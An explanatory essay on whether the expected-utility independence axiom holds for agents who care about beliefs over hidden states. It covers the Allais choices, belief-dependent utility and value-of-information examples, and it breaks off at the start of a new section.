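# Should the independence axiom hold for agents that care about the probabilities of hidden states?

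## What does the independence axiom say?

The independence axiom says, roughly, that if you prefer one gamble to another, you keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. It is one of the main assumptions used to derive expected utility theory, the standard theory of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. On this theory, the agent gives each possible outcome a number, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the largest total.

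Economists and philosophers have argued about the axiom since the 1950s, mostly over choices about money. Agents that care about what they believe raise a less familiar problem. Someone who may carry the gene for an incurable disease can hope that she doesn't, dread that she does, or just want an accurate opinion, and she may never find out. Whether she carries the gene is a *hidden state*, a fact she does not observe directly, and she may care about the probability she gives it for its own sake. Expected utility theory does not easily describe her, because it uses probabilities to weight the things an agent values and does not normally count the probabilities among those things. Whether she has to break the axiom, and whether that would be a fault, depends on exactly what the axiom requires.

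### Lotteries and the four axioms

An *outcome* is whatever the agent may end up with. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. Mixing lotteries A and C gives a new lottery, pA + (1−p)C, which yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The probabilities multiply, so a half chance of a ticket that wins half the time counts as a quarter chance of winning. This assumes *reduction*, meaning that the agent cares about the final probabilities and not about how many draws produced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats reduction as a technicality. That is reasonable for coins and dice, but the assumption is substantive when the agent has to live for a while between the first draw and the second.

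The usual axioms go back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, writing in 1944. Let A ≻ B mean that the agent prefers A to B. In modern form the four are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
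- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every lottery C and every p above 0.

The first three axioms are also disputed. Continuity, for instance, implies that you would accept some small enough chance of death in return for ten dollars. Many people balk at that, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

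The philosopher Gustafsson (2020) gives an everyday example of independence in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. A coin toss decides which of two trips you get. A second coin toss offers the same two trips, but the first trip comes with some extra travel money. You prefer that trip with the money to the same trip without it, so you should prefer the second toss to the first, whatever the other trip is. Here A is the trip with the money, B is the trip without it, C is the other trip and p is one half.

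Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, sets out an argument for the axiom. Suppose you must choose between A and B before the toss of a coin that may be biased. If it lands heads, you get the one you chose. If it lands tails, you get C whatever you chose. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and in that case you are in effect making a plain choice between A and B, so it seems only reasonable to choose as you would have without the coin. The argument is persuasive as long as neither waiting for the coin nor thinking about what tails would have brought changes what A and B are worth to you.

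The version above, which concerns ordinary lotteries with a single draw, is *one-stage independence*. It does more than forbid someone who prefers A to B from preferring the mixture with B to the mixture with A. Gustafsson shows that this weaker condition is not enough to guarantee expected utility, using an agent whose outcomes are good, neutral or "cancelling". The agent values a lottery at the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, or at zero if the difference is negative. It prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but when each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero. The agent never reverses a preference and satisfies the other three axioms, yet no assignment of utilities reproduces its choices, because expected utility would preserve the preference for the good outcome after mixing.

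### Why the axiom makes preferences linear

The effect of independence is easiest to see in a diagram that Machina uses throughout his paper. It shows lotteries over three outcomes, a worst, a middle and a best. The three probabilities add up to one, so any two of them determine the third. The horizontal axis gives the probability of the worst outcome and the vertical axis gives the probability of the best, so the lotteries fill a right-angled triangle. The corner at the origin is the middle outcome for sure, the right corner is the worst for sure, and the top corner is the best for sure. Any move up or to the left is an improvement.

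An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Independence forces these curves to be straight. The proof uses the axiom for indifference, by which equally good lotteries stay equally good when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. This follows from the four axioms together. Let L and M be two lotteries on one curve. Every mixture of L and M lies on the straight segment between them. Replacing L with M in such a mixture gives M mixed with itself, which is just M. Since the agent is indifferent between L and M, the replacement leaves the lottery equally good. So every mixture is exactly as good as M, and the whole segment belongs to the curve.

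The curves must also be parallel. Suppose we mix both L and M, half and half, with a third lottery N anywhere in the triangle. Each point moves halfway towards N, so the segment between them halves in length but keeps its direction. By independence, the agent is still indifferent between the two new points, so the curve through them is parallel to the old one.

Decision theorists call such preferences *linear in the probabilities*. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the middle outcome to the best is worth the same amount whether the best outcome starts at 0%, 50% or 99%. Linearity also means that a single slope, measured anywhere in the triangle, determines how the agent ranks every lottery in it.

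### The theorem, and what utility is

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states the result for any finite number of outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The proof constructs u by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, each outcome x in between is as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and u(x) is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. The proof then takes any lottery L and replaces its outcomes, one at a time, with their matching lotteries. By independence, no replacement changes how good L is. The result is a two-stage lottery whose only final outcomes are the best and the worst. By reduction, this is equivalent to a single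 lottery in which the chance of the best outcome is the sum in the formula. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one, so it ranks lotteries by that sum.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. You are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then has utility 3/4 on a scale from 0 (Amsterdam) to 1 (Cardiff). On a scale from 1 to 5 it has utility 4, and both scales represent your preferences equally well.

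"Utility" in this sense summarizes how an agent trades outcomes against each other under risk. It is derived from the agent's preferences and is not a prior quantity such as pleasure or welfare. The agent need not calculate it or have heard of it. It can't be used to compare people, since two travellers with identical preferences may differ enormously in how much they care about any of the three cities. An agent can also dislike financial risk without violating the theory, because a cautious person's u rises less with each extra dollar. The shape of u is up to the agent, but the probabilities may only enter as multipliers of the utilities.

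The indifference lines in the triangle have slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂), which is the difference in utility between the middle and worst outcomes divided by the difference between the best and middle outcomes. This slope does not depend on the probabilities, so it is the same everywhere in the triangle.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people choose in a way that no utility function can reproduce. The table gives Gustafsson's version in dollars (Allais used 100 million and 500 million francs), presented here as a draw of one ticket from a hundred.

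| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The first choice is between a million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. People commonly take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second. Both preferences are easy to sympathise with. When a million is guaranteed, even a small risk of getting nothing looks foolish. In the second choice you will probably get nothing either way, so one more percentage point of risk seems worth accepting for a much bigger prize.

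Now set the utility of nothing at 0. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means

u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m) + 0.89·u(1m), and therefore 0.11·u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means

0.10·u(5m) > 0.11·u(1m).

These contradict each other, whatever the two utilities are.

Setting aside the 89 tickets shows how the common choices violate independence. Let A be a million for sure, and let B be a 10/11 chance of five million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Gambles 1 and 3 give you A with probability 11%, and Gambles 2 and 4 give you B with probability 11%. The remaining 89% pays a million in both gambles of the first pair and nothing in both gambles of the second. So under independence, someone who prefers A to B should take Gambles 1 and 3, and someone who prefers B to A should take Gambles 2 and 4. Gustafsson notes that a person who is indifferent between A and B can make the common choices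 without violating the "if preferred" form of the axiom. This exception doesn't apply to anyone who accepts the other three axioms, because their indifference between A and B must then carry over to both pairs.

In the triangle, the line from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and the line from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 both have a slope of 10, and the second pair lies far to the right of the first. Choosing Gamble 1 requires indifference curves steeper than 10, and choosing Gamble 4 requires curves flatter than 10. The independence axiom makes the curves parallel straight lines, so no one who satisfies it can make both choices. Machina calls the common pattern "fanning out", in which the curves get flatter and people become more willing to take a risk as the prospects on offer get worse.

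This example is not isolated. Suppose people choose between a good chance of a moderate prize and a lower chance of a larger one, and then both chances are cut by the same factor. This is equivalent to mixing each gamble with the same chance of winning nothing, so the axiom requires their preference to stay the same. According to Machina, experiments have found that people systematically tend to prefer the safer gamble before the cut and the one with the larger prize after it, which unambiguously violates the axiom.

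The statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle* is closely related to the axiom, though his theory does not take probabilities as given. Under this principle, if two acts have the same result whenever some event fails to happen, your preference between them should not depend on what that shared result is. *The Sure Thing Principle* (2022) reprints Savage's example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. He concludes that he should buy it now.

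### A demand of reason or a modelling assumption

Savage made the common Allais choices when he first met the problem, but on reflection he decided that he had made a mistake. His reaction fits one reading of the axiom, as a requirement on any rational agent, which people may fail to meet just as they fail to reason validly. Gustafsson defends this reading on the ground that in some sequences of decisions violators must act against their own preferences. Such a requirement can hold even if most people violate it, but the case for it would be stronger if people accepted it once they understood it. Machina cites three experiments from 1968 to 1974 in which subjects read arguments for and against the expected utility answer and showed no predominant swing towards it.

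The other reading is that independence is an assumption that makes models tractable. If the utility of nothing is set at 0 and that of some large sum at 1, the modeller can ask a person what sure amount she values as much as an even chance of the two. That amount has utility 1/2. Two more questions of the same kind find the amounts with utility 1/4 and 3/4, and a handful of answers is enough to make a prediction for every gamble over the range. On this reading, the axiom holds when the modeller has described the outcomes suitably. If going home with nothing is worse after you have turned down a sure million, because of the disappointment, then "nothing" in Gamble 2 is a different outcome from "nothing" in Gamble 4, and the common choices violate no axiom. Expected utility theory then becomes what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an "organising principle", a way of setting out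 what an agent wants and believes.

A modeller who may split outcomes without limit can make any choices satisfy the independence axiom, and an axiom that nobody can violate is no standard of rationality. Even those who hold the first reading need to split some outcomes, since independence is only plausible when the outcomes include everything that matters to the agent. They need to explain which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about.

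## What are preferences over the probabilities of hidden states?

The woman who may carry the disease gene could care about at least three things: whether she carries it, how likely she thinks it is that she does, and whether her opinion is right. Each gives her a reason to rank one *belief state* above another, where a belief state is the probabilities she assigns to the hidden states at a given time. But not all three conflict with the independence axiom, and the conflicts aren't always where one would expect.

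### Three kinds of agent

Let s be the hidden state, p the belief state, and p(s) the probability that the agent gives to s.

An agent who cares only about the hidden state has a utility u(s) for each state s and values her situation at Σ p(s)u(s), where p(s) is the probability of s. This is ordinary expected utility, and it applies even if she never learns the state. Alaoui (2012), in *The value of useless information*, mentions a husband who may not be the biological father of the child he has raised. He can want very much to be the father, and care about nothing else in the matter, even if he never learns whether he is.

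An agent who cares only about her belief state values her beliefs p at V(p), whatever the truth is. Two women who are 90% sure that they don't carry the gene are equally well off for now, even if one of them carries it. Hope and dread plausibly depend only on beliefs in this way while the answer is years away. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility theory to such feelings.

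An agent can also care about how its belief p relates to the true state s, so that its utility is U(p,s). The clearest example is someone who wants accurate beliefs, for whom 90% confidence in a claim is good if the claim is true and bad if it is false. Philosophers call this kind of value *epistemic utility*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines as a function of both the agent's opinions and the state of the world.

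Values other than accuracy can also take this form. Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, describes a patient who will either stay healthy or develop an incurable degenerative disease in ten years. Let p be the probability she assigns to staying healthy. Caplin sets the value of holding belief p at αp + (1−α) if she stays healthy and at βp if she doesn't. The numbers α and β measure how much her earlier optimism counts in each case. When β is positive, her earlier optimism has value even if she develops the disease.

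### From belief and truth to belief alone

An agent with belief p doesn't know which state is the true one, so to value her situation she has to average U over the states. The only probabilities she has for this are the ones in p:

V(p) = Σ p(s)U(p,s).

The true state has dropped out, and what remains depends on her belief alone. For Caplin's patient the sum is

p(αp + 1 − α) + (1−p)βp = Δp² + (1−Δ)p, where Δ = α − β.

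A patient with α = 0.7 and β = 0.4 therefore has the same V as one with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. A third patient, who cares only about how hopeful she feels, could also have that V. We can't tell these three apart by what they choose to read or which tests they choose to take. Caplin remarks that one can treat the formula as the starting point and forget where it came from.

This also works for future beliefs if the agent is a Bayesian, who revises her probabilities by conditioning them on what she learns. She expects to stay healthy in 90% of the cases in which she will be 90% sure of staying healthy. So for her, a belief of 0.9 always comes with a 90% chance of staying healthy. In Caplin's terms, holding a belief of 0.5 when the chance is really 0.9 is not "personally feasible", meaning that she can't arrange it for herself by looking at evidence.

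The reduction requires that only the belief and the truth matter to the agent. *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) considers someone who feels vindicated or repudiated depending on whether the information she chose turned out to be misleading. She could value two sources of information differently even if they left her with the same belief, so no function of the belief alone can describe her preferences.

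A convenient measure of accuracy is the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the true state. Its best value is 0, which it reaches when the agent gave the true state a probability of 1. The table applies the score to a question with two possible answers.

| Confidence in the likelier answer | Score if that answer is true | Score if it is false | Expected score, V(p) |
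|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | minus infinity | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.325 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

In the first row, the infinite penalty has probability zero, so it adds nothing. In general, V(p) = Σ p(s) ln p(s), which is the negative of the belief state's *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. An agent who wants to be accurate therefore ranks belief states as if she wanted only to be certain.

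### Changing a belief without evidence

Suppose a pill could change an agent's belief from p to q without giving her any evidence. Agents with the same V could value this pill differently. An agent who cares only about her belief would value it at V(q). An agent who cares about both her belief and the true state would value it at Σ p(s)U(q,s), because the pill changes her belief but not the chances of the hidden states.

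Someone tosses a coin and covers it. A pill would make you 90% confident of heads. If you want to be accurate, you refuse it, because taking it would lower your expected log score from −0.693 to ½(−0.105) + ½(−2.303) = −1.204. Someone who just enjoys feeling sure has the same V, minus entropy, but takes the pill because it would raise their V from −0.693 to −0.325.

An agent who cares only about accuracy refuses every pill that would change her belief, if her measure of accuracy is *strictly proper*. A measure is strictly proper if an agent always expects her own belief to score better than any other. The logarithmic score is one example. An agent with probability p expects a belief of x to score p ln x + (1−p) ln(1−x). Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives p/x = (1−p)/(1−x), so the maximum is at x = p. The quadratic score, which penalises a belief by the square of its distance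 from the truth, is also strictly proper.

Caring about the truth in some way isn't enough for this. Suppose Caplin's patient has α = β = 0.4, so that V(p) = p, and starts at even odds. A pill that makes her certain she is healthy is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7 to her, against 0.5 without it, so she takes it. Even a concern for accuracy can fail if its weight depends on what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ben Levinstein's argument that the weight sometimes should vary this way, since the accuracy of your opinions about a particular person matters far more in worlds where you meet and fall in love with them. Suppose a quadratic penalty counts double when a proposition is true. Then an agent at even odds would expect to do best with a belief of 2/3, and would want a pill that produced it.

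Nobody sells such pills, but people may have milder substitutes. In *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) borrow the economists Akerlof and Dickens's distinction between persuading yourself of something directly and choosing sources that are likely to persuade you. Replacing U(p,s) with V(p) is safe only if choosing sources is the one way an agent can influence its beliefs, and the agent updates on those sources as a Bayesian.

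### An agent that likes certainty

An agent who dislikes not knowing a hidden state can break one-stage independence. Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein (2020), in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*, suggest that the thought of a coin landing heads is neither pleasant nor painful, and the same is true of tails, but not knowing which it will be is uncomfortable. Someone who feels this way about a coin under a cup is indifferent between being sure it shows heads and being sure it shows tails, and prefers either to thinking they are equally likely.

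This pattern violates independence. If sure heads and sure tails are equally good, then mixing each half and half with sure tails must give two equally good options. The first mixture is fifty-fifty and the second is still sure tails. So fifty-fifty would have to be as good as sure tails, but she considers it worse.

This argument uses the axiom for indifference, but she also violates the "if preferred" form. She prefers sure heads to fifty-fifty. Mixing each half and half with sure tails gives fifty-fifty and a 25% chance of heads, respectively, so by independence she should prefer fifty-fifty to the 25% chance. But if her V is minus entropy, V is −0.693 at fifty-fifty and −0.562 at 25%, so she prefers the 25% chance, because there she is fairly confident of tails.

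Both arguments require that the agent not learn the result of the mixing. Suppose a fair draw decides whether a coin is placed heads up or tails up. If she doesn't see the draw, her belief is fifty-fifty. If she sees it, she is certain which side is up and has no objection. The final probabilities are the same in both cases, but she values the cases differently, so reduction fails for her.

### Why a curved V may break nothing

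With two hidden states, an agent can satisfy the axiom even if V is not a straight line. Suppose the only question is whether a woman carries the gene, and V rises with her probability p of being free of it. Whether V rises slowly at first and steeply near certainty, or the other way round, she prefers the belief state with the higher p. An ordinary expected utility maximiser with u = 1 for being free of the gene and u = 0 for carrying it has the same ranking. Mixing preserves this ranking, because if p is higher in A than in B, it is still higher after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same C.

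Over two states, preferences satisfy the independence axiom exactly when they always favour a higher p, always favour a lower p, or are indifferent throughout. The preferences of Caplin's patient do so for any Δ between −1 and 1. The slope of Δp² + (1−Δ)p runs from 1−Δ at p = 0 to 1+Δ at p = 1, and both are positive, so the curve rises throughout, whether it bends up or down. The certainty-liking agent violates the axiom because her V falls and then rises.

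The statement "Going from 99% to 100% is worth more to me than going from 50% to 51%" therefore doesn't describe a violation of independence, because it compares the sizes of two improvements and a ranking of belief states only gives their order. The sizes start to matter if she trades her peace of mind against something else, such as money, because there are then more than two outcomes.

These preferences also matter with three hidden states. Suppose a woman may have no disease, a mild form or a severe form, and dread lowers her value by half the probability of the mild form plus the square root of the probability of the severe form. She prefers a 30% chance of the mild form (−0.15) to a 4% chance of the severe form (−0.20). Mixing each option half and half with certainty of the severe form reverses her preference. The first mixture has a 50% chance of the severe form and a 15% chance of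 the mild one, worth −0.782, while the second has a 52% chance of the severe form, worth −0.721. Her preference reverses because raising the chance of the severe form from 0% to 4% adds much more dread than raising it from 50% to 52%.

Even with many states, a curved V satisfies the axiom if it is an increasing function of some linear function of the probabilities, because V then gives the same ranking as the linear function. Alaoui's model has this form. When his agent compares lotteries whose outcome she will never see, she ranks them by the expected value of a function v. For outcomes she will see, she uses another function, u. Within either group she satisfies one-stage independence, and the difference between u and v matters only when she chooses between finding out and not finding out.

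### Signals

A *signal* is a source of information, such as a medical test, a newspaper or a candid friend. Eliaz and Spiegler describe it by the chance of each result in each hidden state. These chances and the agent's prior probabilities determine which belief states she may end up in and how likely each is.

Suppose half of a thousand women carry the gene, and an imperfect test comes out positive for 90% of carriers and 20% of the others. Of the 550 positive results, 450 will come from carriers and 100 from women without the gene. Of the 450 negative results, 50 will come from carriers and 400 from women without it. A woman with a positive result should give herself a 100/550, or 18%, chance of being free of the gene, and a woman with a negative result a 400/450, or 89%, chance. Weighted by how often the results occur, these chances average to 0.55 × 0.182 + 0.45 × 0.889 = 0.5, the probability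 each woman had before the test.

For any signal, the expected new probability of a state s equals its prior probability, p(s). If a result r has probability P(r | s) in state s and probability P(r) overall, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of s as p(s)P(r | s)/P(r). Weighting this by P(r), the chance of seeing r, leaves p(s)P(r | s). Adding this up over all the results gives p(s), since some result must occur. So a Bayesian cannot expect a test to reassure her on average. If one result would raise her probability of s, another would lower it, and the changes, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero.

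In models of such agents, the value of a signal is usually the average of V over the belief states it may produce. This applies expected utility to lotteries whose prizes are belief states, and it requires a two-stage version of independence. The signal's *intrinsic value*, its value when no action depends on it, is this average minus V at the prior. If V is linear, every signal has zero intrinsic value, because the beliefs average to the prior. Intrinsic value is never negative if V is convex (bends upwards) and never positive if V is concave (bends downwards).

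The curvature of Caplin's V determines whether a patient takes the imperfect test, even between patients who rank belief states identically. With Δ = 0.5, the patient values even odds at 0.375 and the test at 0.437, so she takes it. With Δ = −0.5, she values even odds at 0.625 and the test at 0.563, so she declines. Caplin's explanation is that a better signal makes her optimism more likely to occur when she is in fact healthy. She gains if optimism counts for more in that state (α greater than β) and loses if it counts for more when she is going to fall ill.

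The slope of V, by contrast, has no influence on the choice of signals. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that two people with opposite views about which state is desirable can have the same attitude to information. Let p be the probability that a disputed painting is genuine. Its owner has V(p) = p², which rises with p, and a rival collector has V(p) = p² − 2p, which falls. The two functions differ by 2p, a linear term, and every signal leaves the average of a linear term unchanged. The owner and the rival therefore agree on how much every expert report is worth. This is hard to reconcile with the natural idea that people pick their sources to confirm what they would like to believe.

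### Accuracy and the wish to learn

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is a Bayesian, and an agent that wants accuracy has a reason to be one. Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that, under certain conditions, conditioning on the evidence is the only way of revising beliefs that maximises expected epistemic utility. The crucial condition is strict propriety. Before the evidence arrives, the agent plans what to believe after each thing she might learn. Strict propriety ensures that she gets the best expected score by planning to adopt her current probabilities conditional on that evidence. A patient who wants only to feel hopeful has no such reason to be a Bayesian, because she would do better by planning to be optimistic whatever the test result, if she could carry out the plan.

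Accuracy also gives the agent a reason to seek evidence that will never affect what she does. Oddie (1997), in *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, shows that, given a constraint on cognitive value that he calls "cogency", a Bayesian has reason to run an experiment on which nothing practical depends if its result could change what she thinks. Strict propriety leads to the same conclusion. After any result that changes her mind, she expects her new belief to score better than her old one would have. Before looking, she therefore expects to gain on average, as long as some possible result would change her mind. For the imperfect gene test, her expected logarithmic score improves from −0.693 to −0.418. She would take that test if it were free, though a fee or an unpleasant visit to the clinic could outweigh the improvement.

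## Does acting before the truth is known break the axiom?

People often care about the probability of a hidden state only because they have to act before they know the truth. A woman who may carry the disease gene has to decide this year how much to save and whether to have children, and she would decide better if she knew whether she had it. Her uncertainty makes her worse off even if she feels no dread and doesn't value accurate beliefs for their own sake. Information would have *instrumental value* for her, meaning the gain from choosing better actions.

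Having to act before the truth is known can make sensible choices look like violations of independence. Kilobug, a user of the online rationality forum LessWrong, concluded from this that the axiom is wrong in the post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern).

### Two trips and a laptop

The post starts with three possible gifts. Its author likes a trip to Ecuador best, then a new laptop, then a trip to Iceland. One gamble gives an even chance of Ecuador or the laptop, and another gives an even chance of Ecuador or Iceland. The gambles differ only in whether the alternative to Ecuador is the laptop or Iceland, so by independence the one with the laptop should be better.

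But kilobug would rather have the gamble between the two trips. A trip is then certain, so it makes sense to ask for days off work, buy a backpack and start on the passport. It also makes sense to buy a laptop, since the gamble won't provide one. Under the other gamble, any preparation for a trip has a 50% chance of being wasted.

A commenter called benelliott replied that the example contains six outcomes and not three, because each present can arrive with or without preparation. Suppose the six have these utilities (the numbers are only an illustration):

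| Present | After preparing for a trip | Without preparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 10 | 4 |
| Laptop | 5 | 7 |
| Iceland | 6 | 2 |

Someone who knows which prize is coming prepares for a trip but not for the laptop, so she gets 10 for Ecuador, 7 for the laptop or 6 for Iceland, which is the order in the post. If she faces the gamble between Ecuador and the laptop, preparing is worth 7.5 on average and not preparing 5.5. If she faces the gamble between the two trips, preparing is worth 8 on average. An expected utility maximiser with these utilities therefore takes the gamble between the trips, as kilobug does. Independence supports part of this choice, because Iceland (6) is better than a laptop (5) for someone who has already prepared, so the axiom requires her to prefer the gamble that includes Iceland.

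### The passport

Another commenter, gwern, gave a more everyday example. A grandmother will take one of two grandchildren around the world and will toss a coin to decide which. One grandchild has no passport and will apply for one tomorrow, for about $100, so as not to miss the trip if chosen. Gwern saw this as ordinary weighing of a cost against a chance. In reply, kilobug added a second possible gift, a driving licence. The trip is worth 2,000 to someone who has the papers, which cost 100. The licence is worth 1,850 and needs no preparation.

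If the presents are certain, the trip is better, since it is worth 1,900 and the licence is worth 1,850. If each comes with a 50% chance, the licence is better. The trip is then worth half of 2,000, minus 100 for papers she has to buy either way, which is 900. The licence is worth half of 1,850, which is 925. Her preference has reversed, although the only change was to mix each present half and half with getting nothing.

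The table sets out the full decision tree for the 50% offers, where the child has to decide about the papers before the toss.

| Offer | Papers | If she wins the toss | If she loses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pays 100 | Trip, less the fee: 1,900 | Nothing, less the fee: −100 | 900 |
| Trip | Doesn't pay | A trip she can't take: 0 | Nothing: 0 | 0 |
| Licence | Needs none | Licence: 1,850 | Nothing: 0 | 925 |

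She maximises expected utility at every point in this tree. Independence would commit her to the trip only if both gambles had the same outcome after a lost toss, but losing is worth −100 if she has paid for the papers and 0 if she hasn't. She hasn't been offered the mixture that the axiom compares with the licence. That mixture gives a 50% chance of 1,900 and a 50% chance of 0, so it is worth 950.

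The grandmother could offer the mixture by tossing the coin today. The child would then buy the papers only if she had won. The trip would be worth 950 and the licence 925, so she would prefer the trip, as she does under certainty. Mixing therefore does no harm when she sees the result before she has to act. Because the date of the toss matters to her, reduction fails for offers described only by their prizes and probabilities.

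She is not being irrational. If she obeyed independence for "a 50% chance of the trip" and "a 50% chance of the licence", she would take the trip and lose 25 in expected utility.

In the comments, kilobug objected that splitting up real choices like this can produce far too many options, since one can prepare for a trip to many different degrees. On this view, a theory that can't handle choices as people meet them should at least include rules for converting them. Gwern accepted that the conversion can be hard, and compared it to optimisation problems that no computer can solve exactly. Such problems call for approximations, but they don't show that the axioms are false. That seems right, though the modeller still has to convert the choices. As a rule of thumb, benelliott suggested that one can usually ignore a lottery's unrealised outcomes once the agent knows the result, but that if there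 is a long gap between the choice and the result, one should include whatever the agent decides in the gap.

Another objection in the thread is that complete descriptions would make every outcome unique, and the axiom would then apply to nothing. This is a serious worry when the added detail is a feeling or a belief. But here the added detail is a fee, and whether the child pays it doesn't depend on one's theory of choice.

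### Why the value of a decision problem is convex

An *induced preference* is a ranking of lotteries that accounts for the best action the agent can take before each one resolves. The example of the trip and the licence is one case of a general result about induced preferences.

Let s be the hidden state, which may simply be the prize that a lottery is going to yield. The agent has to choose an action a before learning s, and u(a,s) is the utility of the result. The best she can do with belief state p is

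V(p) = max over a of Σ p(s)u(a,s).

This V is always convex. Take any two belief states p and q and let r = λp + (1−λ)q be a mixture of them. For every action a,

Σ r(s)u(a,s) = λ Σ p(s)u(a,s) + (1−λ) Σ q(s)u(a,s) ≤ λV(p) + (1−λ)V(q).

This holds for every action, including the best one at r, so V(r) ≤ λV(p) + (1−λ)V(q), which means V is convex. On a graph, each action gives a straight line, and V is the height of the highest line at each point. For the trip, the lines are 2,000p − 100 if the child pays for the papers and 0 if she doesn't. They cross at p = 5%, where V bends upwards.

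A curved V, convex or not, need not break one-stage independence. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe a student who will go to school a or school b and has to choose a house first. She prefers b wherever she lives, and for either school she would rather live nearby. Suppose school b is worth 10 from the house near b and 7 from the house near a, while school a is worth 6 from the house near a and 2 from the house near b. If the probability of school b is p, her expected utility is 2 + 8p from the house near b and 6 + p from the house near a. V, the larger of the two, bends at p = 4/7 but always increases with p, so she satisfies the axiom for lotteries over the two schools. She would still like to learn which school she will attend before choosing a house, because at even odds that would raise her expected utility from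 6.5 to 8.

The axiom fails when two lotteries are equally good but no action is best for both. Let L and M be two such lotteries, so V(L) = V(M), and let a be the best action for a half-and-half mixture of them. The value of a under the mixture is the average of its values under L and M, neither of which can exceed V(L). The average equals V(L) only if a is a best action for both lotteries. Since no action is, the mixture is worse than either lottery, whereas independence requires it to be equally good.

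In the passport example, a 2/3 chance of the trip and a 2/3 chance of the licence are both worth 1,233, but only the trip requires papers. Suppose a coin decides which of these two offers she gets, and she learns nothing until all the tosses are over. Her best choice is to pay for the papers, which makes the mixture worth 1,183. This is 50 less than either offer alone, which equals the fee times the 50% chance that the coin picks the licence and she doesn't need the papers.

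### Measuring the error

The *expected value of perfect information* is the most that an agent should pay, in units of utility, to learn the hidden state before acting. If she were going to learn it, she would take the best action in each state, and her prospects would be worth

W(p) = Σ p(s) × (max over a of u(a,s)).

W is linear in p because the best result in each state is a fixed number, and it equals V whenever the agent is certain of the state. A modeller who assumes independence would therefore calculate W by finding how much each prize is worth to the agent under certainty and averaging those values, weighted by probability. The true value is V, so the error is W − V, which is the expected value of perfect information.

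For a 50% chance of the trip, W is 950 and V is 900, so perfect information is worth 50. For the licence it is worth nothing, since there is nothing to prepare. The linear calculation puts the chance of the trip ahead by 25, but not knowing the outcome lowers its value by 50, so the licence is better by 25. In general, the linear calculation misranks two gambles when perfect information is worth more for the gamble it ranks higher, by a margin larger than that gamble's apparent lead. This also happens in the laptop example. On the illustrative utilities, the linear calculation puts the gamble with the laptop ahead by 0.5, but not knowing which present is coming lowers the value of that gamble by 1 and leaves the value of the gamble between the trips unchanged.

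The table shows how the error depends on the chance of winning.

| Chance of winning | Trip, V | Licence, V | Trip's lead on the linear calculation | Value of perfect information about the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,900 | 1,850 | 50 | 0 |
| 80% | 1,500 | 1,480 | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | 900 | 925 | 25 | 50 |
| 5% | 0 | 92.5 | 2.5 | 95 |
| 1% | 0 | 18.5 | 0.5 | 19 |

The reversal comes at a 2/3 chance. As the chance falls toward 5%, the child loses more from not knowing, because she is more likely to waste the fee. Below 5% she no longer buys the papers, so she loses only the trips she would have won and could not take, and these become rarer as the chance falls. The post's starting point, that uncertainty causes a loss that is not proportional to the uncertainty, is therefore correct, and expected utility theory implies it.

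### Saving and spending before the income is known

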